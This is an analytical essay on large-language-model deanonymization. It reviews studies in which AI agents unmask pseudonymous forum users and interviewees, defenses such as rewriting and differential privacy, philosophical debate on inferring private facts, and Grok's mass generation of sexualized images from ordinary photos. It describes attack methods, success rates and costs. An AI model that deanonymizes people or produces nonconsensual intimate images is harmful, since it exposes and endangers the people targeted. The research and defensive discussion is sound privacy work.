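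In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) mostly tested people who were not hiding their identities, because they did not want to unmask Reddit or Hacker News users who were. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web access a description of each person. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to answer for nearly all the others, which gives 67 percent recall at 90 percent precision. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. In two small groups of Reddit users, the agent identified 13 of 25 academics with 72 percent precision, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice with 90 percent precision.

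A test on the open web cannot separate the model's contribution from the search engine's, so the researchers also ran closed-world tests, in which the system chooses from a fixed set of candidates. One test matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. The other two split each Reddit user's posts into two sets and asked the system to match them. One split posts about films by the community they appeared in, and the other split comments into an earlier and a later period, at least a year apart.

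For comparison, they adapted the classical method that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used in 2008 to identify people in anonymized film ratings that Netflix had released for a contest. The method compares lists of separate facts, such as films rated or places worked, and gives more weight to rare ones.

| Test | Accounts to match | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Classical method, recall at 99% precision |
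|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 987 | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit film communities | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Earlier and later Reddit comments | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

The study's headline figure is up to 68 percent recall at 90 percent precision. This is close to the last result in the table and to the 68.3 percent from the LinkedIn test with a pool of only 1,000 candidates. The figures for 99 percent precision seem less stable, because a separate analysis of pool size gives 33.0 percent instead of 45.1 percent for what looks like the same LinkedIn test.

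In the film test, recall at 90 percent precision rose with the amount a person had written, from 3.1 percent for people who had discussed only one film in both places to 48.1 percent for those who had discussed ten or more.

The classical method's near-zero scores make the models look better at matching than they are. In the test of earlier and later comments, for example, the classical method knew only which Reddit communities a person had posted in, while the models could use what the person wrote there. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on the Netflix ratings, where both had the same data and a pool of 1,000 people. Given eight of a person's ratings, with some errors added, both the classical method and GPT-5 found the right person about 99 percent of the time. With only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2 percent of the time, the classical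 method 56 to 60 percent, and Claude 4.5 53.3 percent. The models' main advantage seems to be that they can work from ordinary prose, which is what most people leave behind online.

### Wrong names

Suppose 1,000 pseudonymous accounts each have a true match among the candidates. With 68 percent recall, the system names 680 of them correctly. With 90 percent precision, it gives about 756 answers in total, so about 76 are wrong. It declines to answer for the remaining 244.

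Every account in the table had a true match, but in practice many would not, because plenty of forum users have no LinkedIn profile. Any profile the system picks for them is wrong. Suppose the 1,000 accounts are mixed in with 99,000 that have no match, and the system wrongly names someone for 2 percent of those. That adds 1,980 wrong names to the original 76. The 680 correct names would then be only a quarter of the answers, even though the system itself has not changed. Medical screening has the same problem when a disease is rare, because most positive results come from healthy people.

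An attacker can respond by accepting only the most certain matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a version of their system would still reach about 9 percent recall at 90 percent precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. I

 think this estimate is much weaker than it looks.

Among 10 million accounts, 1,000 would have a match, and the system would name 90 of those correctly. To keep 90 percent precision, it could give only ten wrong names across the other accounts, or about one per million. But the researchers tested only 5,000 accounts without a match. Even if the system made no mistakes on those, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 5,000. At that rate, it would produce about 6,000 wrong names along with the 90 correct ones.

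A confident but wrong inference can clearly do harm, though it is debatable whether a correct one wrongs anyone. After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, Reddit users identified one of the suspects as Sunil Tripathi, a student who had gone missing a month earlier. He had nothing to do with the attack and was already dead, and his family received many hostile messages while they were still looking for him. People who are misidentified cannot protect themselves by posting less, because they did not write the posts in question. A wrong match can also attribute a stranger's illness, debts or opinions to them.

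Models often name the wrong person. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names. They removed the direct identifiers and told models to identify the speakers. The best five of 15 combinations of model and settings identified 47 to 48 percent correctly. When the right person appeared in the search results but the model gave a different answer, it named someone else in 81.6 percent of cases.

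Only some models' stated confidence helps identify correct answers. For the six strongest combinations, keeping only high-confidence answers raised precision from 18–45 percent to 89–97 percent. But when DeepSeek V4 Flash had no web search, its answers marked "very high" confidence were right 55 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent when it could search. Someone who reads a single confident answer can't easily tell whether it is reliable.

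### Who was easy to find

People who link to their LinkedIn page from a forum profile are not trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues say the edited profiles of such people are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Splitting one account in two avoids this problem, but the two halves probably resemble each other more than someone's secret account resembles their official one.

Success rates are much lower on material that someone had really tried to anonymize. Anthropic has published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the 125 scientists interviewed and believe they succeeded with nine. Wen and Li went through all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. The researchers had no list of true identities to check against, so some of these matches may be wrong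 and others may have been missed.

In 2006, the internet company AOL released its users' search histories with numbers in place of names. Ko and colleagues chose 40 of these histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, and an AI agent identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. The agent also identified one person from 30 anonymized chatbot conversations. The researchers could be sure this match was right because the conversations came from their own group of at most 12 people.

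Memorization may also have helped the models. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training datasets include Hacker News and Reddit. They point out that their system did better when the models reasoned for longer, which memory alone would not explain. This is modest evidence, because longer reasoning might also help a model use what it remembers. Wen and Li tested this more directly by switching off web search. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still identified 15 to 28 percent of the speakers.

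It makes little difference to the person identified whether a model had memorized their public biography or looked it up. Either way, the model had to infer that the biography and the anonymous interview described the same person. But memorization affects how far the results generalize, because everyone in Wen and Li's sample had volunteered for public questioning.

### Practical obscurity

Lermen and colleagues conclude that the practical obscurity of pseudonymous users "no longer holds". The term comes from a US Supreme Court case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). Journalists had asked the FBI for its file on a man's arrests and convictions. Much of the information in such a file is public but scattered among courthouses and police stations around the country. The Court let the FBI withhold the file, reasoning that a summary in one place threatens privacy in a way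 that scattered records do not. It gave weight to the "practical obscurity" created by the difficulty of searching those records.

Pseudonymous writers have relied on the same kind of protection, because hardly anyone would spend days reading all their posts.

The conclusion is well supported as a claim about cost. An investigation that might take a person hours now takes an agent minutes and costs a few dollars. This makes it practical for a jealous former partner to try it on one account, or for a government to try it on a million. Two of Wen and Li's five best combinations used open-weight models, so no company could stop this by closing customers' accounts.

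The claim is too strong if it covers everyone who uses a pseudonym. Recall was 3.1 percent for people with one film in common, and the rate on real interviews was 3.4 percent, so most people in both groups remained unidentified. Someone who posts rarely, uses a new name each time and has little about themselves online probably still has a good deal of obscurity, while a specialist with an unusual job and ten years of chatty posts probably has very little.

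That protection is also likely to shrink, because old posts stay online while models improve. Someone who wrote a post in 2015 could hardly have planned for the models of 2025 or 2026. On a set of 143 artificial interviews, each solved by at least one model, GPT-4.1 Mini from April 2025 identified 42.0 percent of the speakers with web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95.1 percent at its highest reasoning setting. Part of the gap may be due to the older model's small size.

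### Whether people can protect themselves

In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a blog post about the study, Lermen advises people to ask whether a team of smart investigators could identify them from their posts. The advice is sensible, but many people are bad at judging what their writing reveals.

Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, surveyed 240 people in the United States. Each participant read four short artificial comments and judged which of eight attributes a model could infer from them. Participants recognized the inferable attribute 48 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for random answers. They did best on location, at 67 percent, and worst on occupation, at 21 percent.

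The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28 percent of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT succeeded 50 percent of the time when given the same information and a simple request. Rescriber, a tool that removes personal details from text, succeeded 24 percent of the time when it replaced details with placeholders and 12 percent when it generalized them, though its designers built it to catch explicit details rather than clues.

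Most people tried paraphrasing, which usually left the clue in place. In one comment, a taxi driver said people respected "me driving them around" more after the driver turned 30. A participant changed this to giving people rides, and the model could still infer the occupation. In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing worked 37 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for leaving the clue out, 67 percent for making it more general and 71 percent for making it ambiguous. The researchers had sought equal numbers of successes and failures for this sample, so the percentages overstate how often each method works, but they are better evidence that paraphrasing is the weakest of these methods.

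Rewrites that hid the private information moved further from the original meaning than those that failed to hide it. The difference looks small on an automatic measure of similarity, but that measure gives high scores easily, and nearly all the rewrites scored above 0.9 out of 1. One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the Residenz, a palace in Munich. ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace", but the model still inferred Munich. A participant hid the city by writing about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed man, but that version is no use to a reader who wants to visit the palace.

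Software that simply masks names and places does not remove enough. When Staab and colleagues ran their Reddit comments through a commercial anonymization tool, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 percent to about 55 percent, even though the tool had removed the places it detected. Wen and Li compared several stronger methods on their 143 interviews, where the models were right 75.1 percent of the time on average before any changes:

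| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Average accuracy afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and places | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Removing passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with plausible false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

The share of characters changed is a poor measure of how much meaning is lost. False details alter less than 1 percent of the text, but they make an interview unreliable for anyone who wants to study it. A forum user might not mind giving the wrong home town, unless other people are relying on their advice about local schools. The protection is also incomplete, because some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. False details may also lead an attacker to an innocent stranger.

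Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, combine rewriting a post with adding a short string of text to the end, which is meant to make a model refuse to guess or guess wrongly. On open models, the combination cut the accuracy of inferences from around 50 percent to below 5 percent. The rewriting removes detail, but the string leaves the writer's own words alone and only adds some odd text at the end. Creating the string requires access to a model's internal probabilities, so only the rewriting is available for closed models. The string also does nothing to stop a human reader, and it may not work on a model released after the post went up.

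Photographs are easier to protect in one respect, because the most precise clues tend to be small. Shi and colleagues built a tool that edits a few of these details so that the picture seems to come from somewhere else. The share of pictures that Gemini 3 Flash placed within a kilometer of their true location fell from 25.71 to 3.81 percent, and the edited pictures still looked much like the originals. Such edits are fine for a holiday snapshot but unsuitable for a picture that has to show a place accurately, such as a news photograph.

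AI companies can also instruct their models not to identify people, but this can make the models less useful. In Wen and Li's test, a privacy instruction cut average accuracy from 75.1 to 21.6 percent. With the instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody, although the right person's name still appeared in its search results for 62 percent of the interviews. Ko and colleagues tried a similar instruction on small invented data tables. Without it, models sometimes linked records to a person even when the user had only asked for an ordinary analysis. Claude 4.5 did this in 70 to 80 percent of cases without the instruction and in 7 percent with it, with little loss of usefulness. But when users asked about a particular person, for example to investigate fraud, the instruction cut the share of tasks Claude 4.5 completed from 99 to 45 percent.

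Writers who hide every identifying fact may still be recognizable by their style. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, used a language model to identify texts by the same author among tens of thousands of candidates, including anonymized reviews, with accuracy well above chance. Rewriting new posts before publishing them also does not protect old ones, and deleting the old ones helps only if nobody has kept a copy.

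## Whether inferring a private fact violates privacy

GPT-4 worked out the Reddit users' ages and home towns from clues they had published themselves. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who pieces such clues together wrongs the writer. They mostly argue about a moral right to privacy, which may be broader or narrower than the rights the law recognizes.

### The X-ray and the prediction

In *The Right to Privacy* (1975), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined someone who keeps a picture in a wall safe, and another person who looks at it with an X-ray device. Nearly everyone agrees that this violates the owner's right to privacy. Munch (2021), in *Don’t Look*, argues that a prediction can violate it too:

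1. Looking into someone's safe with an X-ray device violates their privacy.
2. A statistical prediction can yield the same content, with similar evidential weight.
3. No other difference between the X-ray and the prediction matters morally.
4. So the prediction can violate privacy too.

The conclusion follows from a principle Munch calls Parity, which holds that cases alike in every morally relevant respect deserve the same treatment. Each prediction is an inference that a person with one feature probably has another, because most people with the first feature also have the second.

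Hardly anyone disputes that it is wrong to use an X-ray to look inside someone's safe. It still seems wrong if the safe holds only a copy of a letter the owner has already published, even though the intruder learns nothing new. At least part of the wrong therefore seems to lie in the intrusion, and predicting a private fact from public ones involves no intrusion.

Munch can accept this, because *Don't Look* holds that privacy violations can be wrong for several reasons. Munch considers whether each of the leading explanations of why they are wrong also applies to predictions. Andrei Marmor's *What Is the Right to Privacy?* (2015), for example, grounds the right in people's interest in reasonable control over how they present themselves to others. An employee who hides an illness loses that control if the boss reads the medical file, and loses nearly as much if the boss becomes 95 percent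 sure of the illness by calculation. In either case, the boss can also refuse the employee a promotion because of the illness.

The claim about evidential weight is harder to defend, because two pieces of evidence can make a fact equally probable and still differ in kind. Suppose 1,000 people attend a concert and only ten bought tickets. Any given spectator is 99 percent likely to have sneaked in, but few people would fine one on that basis alone. One explanation is that the figure would be the same for a spectator who had paid, whereas a guard who watched the gate would probably say something different about that person. An X-ray picture is like the guard's testimony because it depends on what is in the safe, while a prediction from the type of car someone drives is like the concert figure because it stays the same however the driver votes.

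This difference weakens the comparison for predictions about members of a group, but it matters much less when a language model reads a person's own writing. The driver complained about hook turns because they drove in Melbourne, and would have had none to complain about in Leeds. The comment depends on the fact it reveals, much as the X-ray picture does. Munch's argument is therefore stronger for this kind of inference than for the statistical kind that *Don't Look* discusses.

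The claim that no other difference matters is the easiest to attack. Munch concedes that such arguments are rarely decisive, because a critic can always propose a difference that nobody has considered. One candidate is the experience of being exposed. A hidden camera in a bathroom seems much worse than inferring from the water meter that someone is taking a shower. But the camera also shows what the person looks like, so the two methods do not reveal the same information. If the secret is a debt or a diagnosis, seeing the document adds little to knowing what it says.

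### Permission to look and permission to infer

Permission is a more promising explanation. The owner of the safe never let anyone look inside, whereas a driver lets everyone on the street see the car. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the Inference Principle, under which someone who obtains information legitimately may draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In a brief reply to Munch, Mainz suggests that this explains why people object to the X-ray but often not to the prediction.

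In one example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis at home, and sends pictures. Smith would rather keep his kidney failure from Tom, but doesn't realize that people on dialysis have failing kidneys. Tom infers that Smith's kidneys are failing. In another example, a data scientist trains a model on public databases and finds that owners of a certain type of pickup truck are very likely to vote Republican. The data scientist's neighbor hides his politics but constantly talks about his truck, which is of that type, so the data scientist infers that he probably votes Republican. Mainz thinks neither inference violates anyone's rights.

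The main argument for the principle is based on Robert Nozick's theory of property, in which a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just starting point through just steps. Tom obtained both facts legitimately and reasoned correctly, so it is hard to see at what point he could have violated anyone's privacy.

However, steps that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. Anyone may glance at a neighbor's front door, but logging every arrival and departure for a year is more intrusive than all of those glances combined. The Supreme Court relied on the same idea in its reasoning about practical obscurity.

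Mainz could reply that nobody obtains such a log legitimately. But then whether the principle permits an inference depends largely on what counts as obtaining information legitimately, which Mainz deliberately leaves open. A critic could accept the Inference Principle and still condemn a company that copies a forum to profile its users, on the grounds that forum users permit strangers to read their posts but not to copy them in bulk. Mainz also concedes that companies and governments may have obtained much of the personal data they hold illegitimately, and the principle does not excuse inferences from such data.

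A further argument is that an inference is a thought, and merely having a thought or knowing a fact cannot violate anyone's rights. Thomson held this view about knowledge, and many philosophers share it. Munch, however, defends the possibility that privacy rights bear directly on what people ought to believe, though this would require some controversial claims about knowledge and belief to be true. Schneider (2024), in *Analogous Wrongs*, compares invasions of privacy with discrimination and proposes that invasions of privacy consist of states of mind, such as knowing something about another person, that are wrong because they rest on illicit reasons for belief.

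The freedom of thought does little to justify using a model to infer private facts. Mainz points out that the computer draws the inference in the truck example, so even people who believe that thoughts can violate rights need not object. But using a computer also removes an excuse, because a person chooses to run a program on someone else's posts, whereas Tom could hardly help concluding that Smith's kidneys had failed.

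### Samaritans Radar

In 2014 the Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity in the United Kingdom and Ireland, launched an app called Radar. It alerted users when someone they followed on Twitter posted public tweets that suggested distress or suicidal thoughts. The app did not notify the people whose tweets it scanned or ask for their consent. The charity said that because all the data was public, "user privacy is not an issue". Critics started a petition within a couple of days, and the charity permanently withdrew the app nine days after launch.

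Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, argue that the Samaritans misunderstood what people give up when they tweet. People can only waive a right on purpose. A driver who absentmindedly leaves the keys in a car has not given the car away, and people who publish one fact likewise keep their right to privacy over another fact that they did not know it would reveal.

Rumbold and Wilson imagine Annabel, a famous actress who posts her DNA profile online to promote medical research. She wants to keep her rare genetic disorder private, but doesn't know that a specialist can detect it from the profile. A researcher does so and tells the newspapers. Under the Inference Principle, the inference doesn't violate her rights, because she published the profile herself. But Rumbold and Wilson think the researcher violates her privacy, because she never meant to reveal the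 disorder.

Their view could rule out much of ordinary social life. If Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and deduced her illness from her stories, he would infringe her right to privacy even if he told nobody. Rumbold and Wilson accept this but limit the duty not to infer private facts. People do not have to avoid conclusions they can't help drawing. For example, someone who tastes a friend's coq au vin may realize at once that the friend did not spend the summer training as a chef. The duty also covers only facts that an observer has reason to think the person wanted to keep private. Even then, other considerations can outweigh it, such as a family's need to know that a daughter has lost her job so that they can help her.

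This gives people who analyze public data a fairly usable rule, which is that they should not infer or disclose anything they have reason to think the person wished to keep private. Under this rule, Rumbold and Wilson would allow researchers to detect seasonal flu from tweets but not suicidal thoughts. One of their reasons is that flu carries no social stigma, though that would have been harder to say about a cough during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020.

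Mainz objects that people can waive a right by accident. On some accounts, consent is an act of communication, so it depends on what a person's behavior conveys rather than on what they intend. Accidental waiver is plausible for Smith, who told a doctor about his dialysis, but less so for Annabel, because publishing a DNA profile conveys nothing about a diagnosis to most people, including her.

Mainz's other main objection is that the duty would make absurd demands. A man who knows that he cannot help inferring his neighbor's politics from the truck would have to look away when the neighbor drives up, or cover his ears when the neighbor talks about it. He might even have to avoid a logic course. Rumbold and Wilson allow that a duty may lapse when it would be unreasonably burdensome to fulfill, though they admit that the boundary is vague. Whether or not the objection succeeds for human observers,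 it has little force against Radar, because developers can decline to build an app without taking such measures.

### The norms of a setting

In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out most fully in *Privacy in Context* (2009), privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting it comes from. According to Rumbold and Wilson's summary, these norms depend on the type of information, the roles of the subject, sender and recipient, and the terms on which the information is shared. For example, if a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence and the doctor tells the patient's employer, the doctor violates the patient's privacy because the recipient and terms have changed, even though the information is the same.

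On this view, no information is simply "public", because norms apply even to what people say in the street. Tweets about a bad week normally reach followers who happen to be reading. Radar used such tweets to assess someone's mental health and sent the assessment as an alert to any follower who had signed up, whether a worried friend or a bully.

Contextual integrity fits inference less neatly than disclosure. Annabel's researcher inferred her diagnosis, so no one sent the information. We can still ask whether people in the researcher's position normally learn such things about a stranger, and what they may do with them. But when a technology is new, there may be no settled norm. Nissenbaum presumes in favor of existing norms but accepts a new practice if it better serves the values and purposes of the setting. The Samaritans could have argued that preventing suicide does this. The theory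 identifies what they would have had to argue about, but it does not settle whether they were right.

### A guessed pregnancy

Suppose a woman has told nobody that she is pregnant, and a friend guesses it after seeing her turn down wine twice. Under the Inference Principle, the friend has violated no right. Rumbold and Wilson would agree if the thought came to the friend without her trying. If the friend knew that the woman wanted to keep the matter private and began to study her for further signs, they would say that the friend infringed the woman's privacy, even if she told nobody. Under contextual integrity, friends may ordinarily notice such things, but passing the guess on to the woman's employer would break the norms of friendship.

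Munch's argument shows only that some inferences can violate privacy. Whether a particular inference does so depends on what makes privacy violations wrong. If they are wrong because the information might be misused, a discreet friend who infers a private fact probably doesn't violate privacy.

A company can make the same guess about millions of women. Charles Duhigg reported in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2012 that the American retailer Target had done something like this. Its analysts identified about 25 products that together indicated how likely a shopper was to be pregnant, so that Target could send coupons at the right time. Target had an ordinary reason to hold the records, because the shoppers had bought these products from it.

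Discussing a similar case involving Facebook, Mainz argues that the number of people makes no difference in principle, so if one guess violates no right, a million guesses don't either. Any wrong would have to come from how the company uses the guesses, for instance to manipulate people.

That is right as far as the number goes, but Target differed from the friend in other ways. It set out to detect pregnancies rather than stumbling on one, and it had every reason to know that many women keep the early months private. Under Rumbold and Wilson's rule, this makes the company's guess a clearer infringement than the friend's. Under the norms of shopping, a store knows what its customers bought but not which of them are pregnant. A person who uses a model to search one acquaintance's posts for signs of pregnancy is closer to Target than to the friend, even though only one woman is involved.

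If the guess is false, perhaps because the shopper was buying for her sister, it is less clear that the wrong done to her is a violation of privacy. Mainz finds it strange to say that producing a false belief about someone violates their privacy, and limits the principle's examples to correct inferences. A false guess reveals no fact about the shopper, even if she loses a promotion because of it. In 1960, the American legal scholar William Prosser included publicity that puts someone in a "false light" among the four kinds of privacy wrong, though a private guess involves no publicity.

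Munch raises a related puzzle about a gay man whom the evidence makes extremely likely not to be gay. People who learn this know something true about the evidence but are likely to believe something false about him. Munch notes conflicting intuitions about whether he has lost privacy. The X-ray comparison supports treating the attempt itself as a wrong, since a person who misreads a blurry picture of the safe has still looked inside. If so, a company that deliberately profiles people cannot defend itself by showing that its guesses were inaccurate.

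### Facts that other people give away

A person can also lose a secret without disclosing anything. The leading example in Munch and Mainz's *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies* is Peter, who takes a genetic test and announces online that he has a hereditary predisposition to heart disease. His identical twin, Carl, is furious. Carl had learned the same thing years earlier and kept quiet because telling anyone would have exposed Peter.

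Both brothers can appeal to the right to privacy, which seems to include a right to share facts about oneself and a right to keep others from learning them. A privacy dependency exists when one person's disclosure lets others infer something about someone else. The inference about Carl is certain because identical twins share the relevant genes, but most dependencies yield only probabilities. For instance, a driver who reveals both a type of truck and a vote helps establish a pattern that others can use to infer how other drivers probably voted.

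Munch and Mainz argue that people generally do not wrong others by sharing facts about themselves, because a duty should depend only on facts that the person who has it can find out. In their example, Miles tells a friend that his brother has been behaving strangely. Miles carefully leaves out anything medical, but the friend has been reading medical journals and works out what is wrong. It would be unfair to say Miles did wrong, because he could not have known what the friend would be able to infer. If Miles had stayed silent to prevent an inference the friend would not have made anyway, he would have given up the conversation for no benefit.

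The same reasoning applies to what people reveal about themselves. A man who tells a friend where he spent his holiday cannot foresee everything she might infer from it. Munch and Mainz therefore think it would be unfair to treat him as having permitted all those inferences when he gave permission only for the fact he shared.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Mainz's earlier claim that people who waive their right over some information also waive it over whatever follows from that information. The Inference Principle could still be true if people have no right against inferences, a possibility Munch and Mainz leave open, because there would then be nothing to waive. But it can no longer be justified by claiming that people consented to the inference by posting the clue.

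The twins are an exception. Peter could have foreseen the effect on Carl because everyone knows that identical twins share their genes. Munch and Mainz also accept that organizations that release anonymized databases have a duty to guard against deanonymization, because the risk is well known in their profession. If the duty grows with what people can foresee, cheap models should gradually extend it. Miles could now ask a chatbot what his story reveals about his brother before he tells it, though he still could not know what else his friend had read.

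Permission to share a fact does not settle what the recipient may do with it. Mainz considers someone without a Facebook account whose political views the company infers from those of their friends. This person has not disclosed anything or waived any privacy rights, but the Inference Principle still permits the inference if Facebook obtained the friends' information legitimately. Mainz argues that people constantly make similar guesses about their acquaintances' friends, and that forbidding such guesses would require an extreme revision of privacy rights. Solon Barocas and Nissenbaum call the underlying problem the "tyranny of the minority", because a few people's willingness to disclose something can expose everyone who resembles them.

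### Differential privacy

Computer scientists have a precise definition of privacy that deals with exactly this kind of exposure. Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, applies to a procedure that takes in a dataset and produces an output, such as a table of statistics. The procedure satisfies the definition if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of *e* to the power ε, where *e* is about 2.718. In symbols, for every two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one person's record, and every set *S* of possible outputs,

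Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

where *M* is the procedure and exp(ε) means *e* to the power ε. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more.

If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105. Suppose an insurer reads the published statistics and decides whether to raise a woman's premium. If the chance of an increase is 10 percent without her record in the data, it is between 9.05 and 11.05 percent with it. This holds whatever the insurer already knows about her, as long as her record affects the insurer only through the statistics. The protection weakens as releases accumulate. Ten releases with an ε of 0.1 each can together have an ε of 1, which allows a factor of 2.72.

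This works only if the procedure involves chance. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of Jessie, a 52-year-old woman who answers a survey. The data contain 523 women of her age with her record and 522 without it. A procedure that published the exact count would reveal her age to anyone who knew that 522 of the other respondents were women of that age. The usual remedy is to add a random number to the count. For an ε of 0.1, the published figure would typically be off by about ten, which hides whether any one woman was counted but hardly matters to a planner.

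The definition compares the output produced with a person's record to the output produced without it, rather than what people knew before publication to what they know afterward. Kifer and colleagues, most of whom worked at the US Census Bureau, defend this choice with the example of smoking and cancer. A large study of volunteers helped establish the link. Anyone who reads it and then sees a young chain smoker can conclude that the smoker has a high risk of lung cancer. The smoker may not welcome this, especially if an insurer draws the same conclusion. But the study ended before the smoker was born, so it cannot have revealed anything from their record.

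The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 US census. Critics tested how well census data helped to predict the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with the protected data as with the older data, and the critics concluded that the new system might not provide universal privacy protection. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that the system had worked as intended, because it preserved a pattern in the population while protecting the people who answered the census. They wrote that to call such an inference a violation "is to define science to be a privacy attack".

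This is a convincing defense of the study and the census, but applying the pattern to a named person may still be wrong. Researchers can discover that pregnant women tend to buy certain products without using that discovery to find out whether a particular customer is pregnant. Munch could accept everything in the letter about the research and still object to that use.

Part of the disagreement is about what "privacy" means. Kifer and colleagues distinguish privacy, a person's ability to control access to information about themselves, from confidentiality, an organization's ability to prevent disclosure of what it has collected. They note that computer scientists often say "privacy" when they mean confidentiality, as in the name "differential privacy". An inference can reduce someone's privacy without breaching the confidentiality of a dataset.

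Ghosh and Kleinberg (2017), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, accept that people do not generally regard the smoking inference as a violation, but they think it may sometimes be desirable to protect people from inferences based on other people's data. They measure inferential privacy by the largest factor by which an observer could revise their belief about one person's data after seeing the output. Unlike differential privacy's guarantee, this measure depends on what the observer believed beforehand.

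If people's data are independent, the two measures agree. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain worker has an infection, and then sees a count of infected workers published with an ε of 0.1. If the workers' infections are independent, the observer's estimate can rise to at most 52.5 percent.

Suppose the observer knows that the infection spread either to all 100 workers in an office or to none of them. The true count is then 100 or zero, and a random error of about ten will almost never hide which, so the observer becomes almost certain whether each worker was infected. The procedure still satisfies differential privacy, because removing any one record would change the count by at most one.

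Real data usually lie between these extremes. Ghosh and Kleinberg prove that differential privacy also limits inferences when the connections between people are weak or when each person resembles only a few others. In some of their models with stronger connections, such as those that heredity, contagion and friendship can produce, a tiny increase in ε past a critical value greatly increases what an observer can infer. Someone who publishes data about families or friends therefore can't judge the risk of inference from ε alone.

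A developer can also train a language model with differential privacy. If the developer treats everything one person wrote as a single record, the guarantee limits how much the finished model can depend on any one person's data. This protects against memorization, but the model can still learn that drivers make hook turns in Melbourne, because many people have written about them and no single person's posts matter much. Like the link between smoking and cancer, this is general knowledge that the method is meant to preserve.

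When someone later gives the model a stranger's comment about a hook turn, the guarantee does not cover the comment because it is not part of the training data. The answer is supposed to depend on the comment. Suppose a model answers "Melbourne" 1 percent of the time without the comment. If its answers had to satisfy differential privacy for the comment, with an ε of 0.1, it could answer "Melbourne" at most about 1.1 percent of the time with it. That would protect the driver only by making the model almost useless for the task, and an attacker could choose another model.

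## Fake intimate images made from public photographs

Fake intimate images are the clearest case of substitution, even though they reveal no true fact about anyone, because making them requires no private photograph that the victim could guard. Someone who wanted to circulate a nude picture of a particular woman usually had to get a real one from her, a former partner or a private account. Generative AI can now produce a fake from a school portrait.

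To protect themselves, people would have to keep every recognizable picture of their face out of public view, but they often don't control which pictures are published. Students, for example, do not usually decide whether their picture appears in the yearbook. Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued over images made with the chatbot Grok. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the abusers used one plaintiff's high school yearbook and homecoming photographs.

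### The Grok episode

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, which has a public account on X (formerly Twitter). Users can ask the account to alter a picture, and it posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, Musk announced that users could edit images on X with one click. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) describes how people soon began asking Grok to undress women and children in ordinary photos posted online.

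Use of the feature jumped on December 29 and again on December 31, when Musk shared an altered picture of himself. Three groups tried to measure what followed. The European nonprofit AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) on January 5. On January 22, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) published an analysis for The New York Times, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026).

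| Count | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 to January 1 | about 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | 525,000 | at least 41% were sexualized images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 | 65% were sexualized images of people, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |

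The Times total of 4.4 million covers images of every kind, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The total came from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The reporters ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to detect women and one to classify whether the picture was sexual. They then checked a selection by hand.

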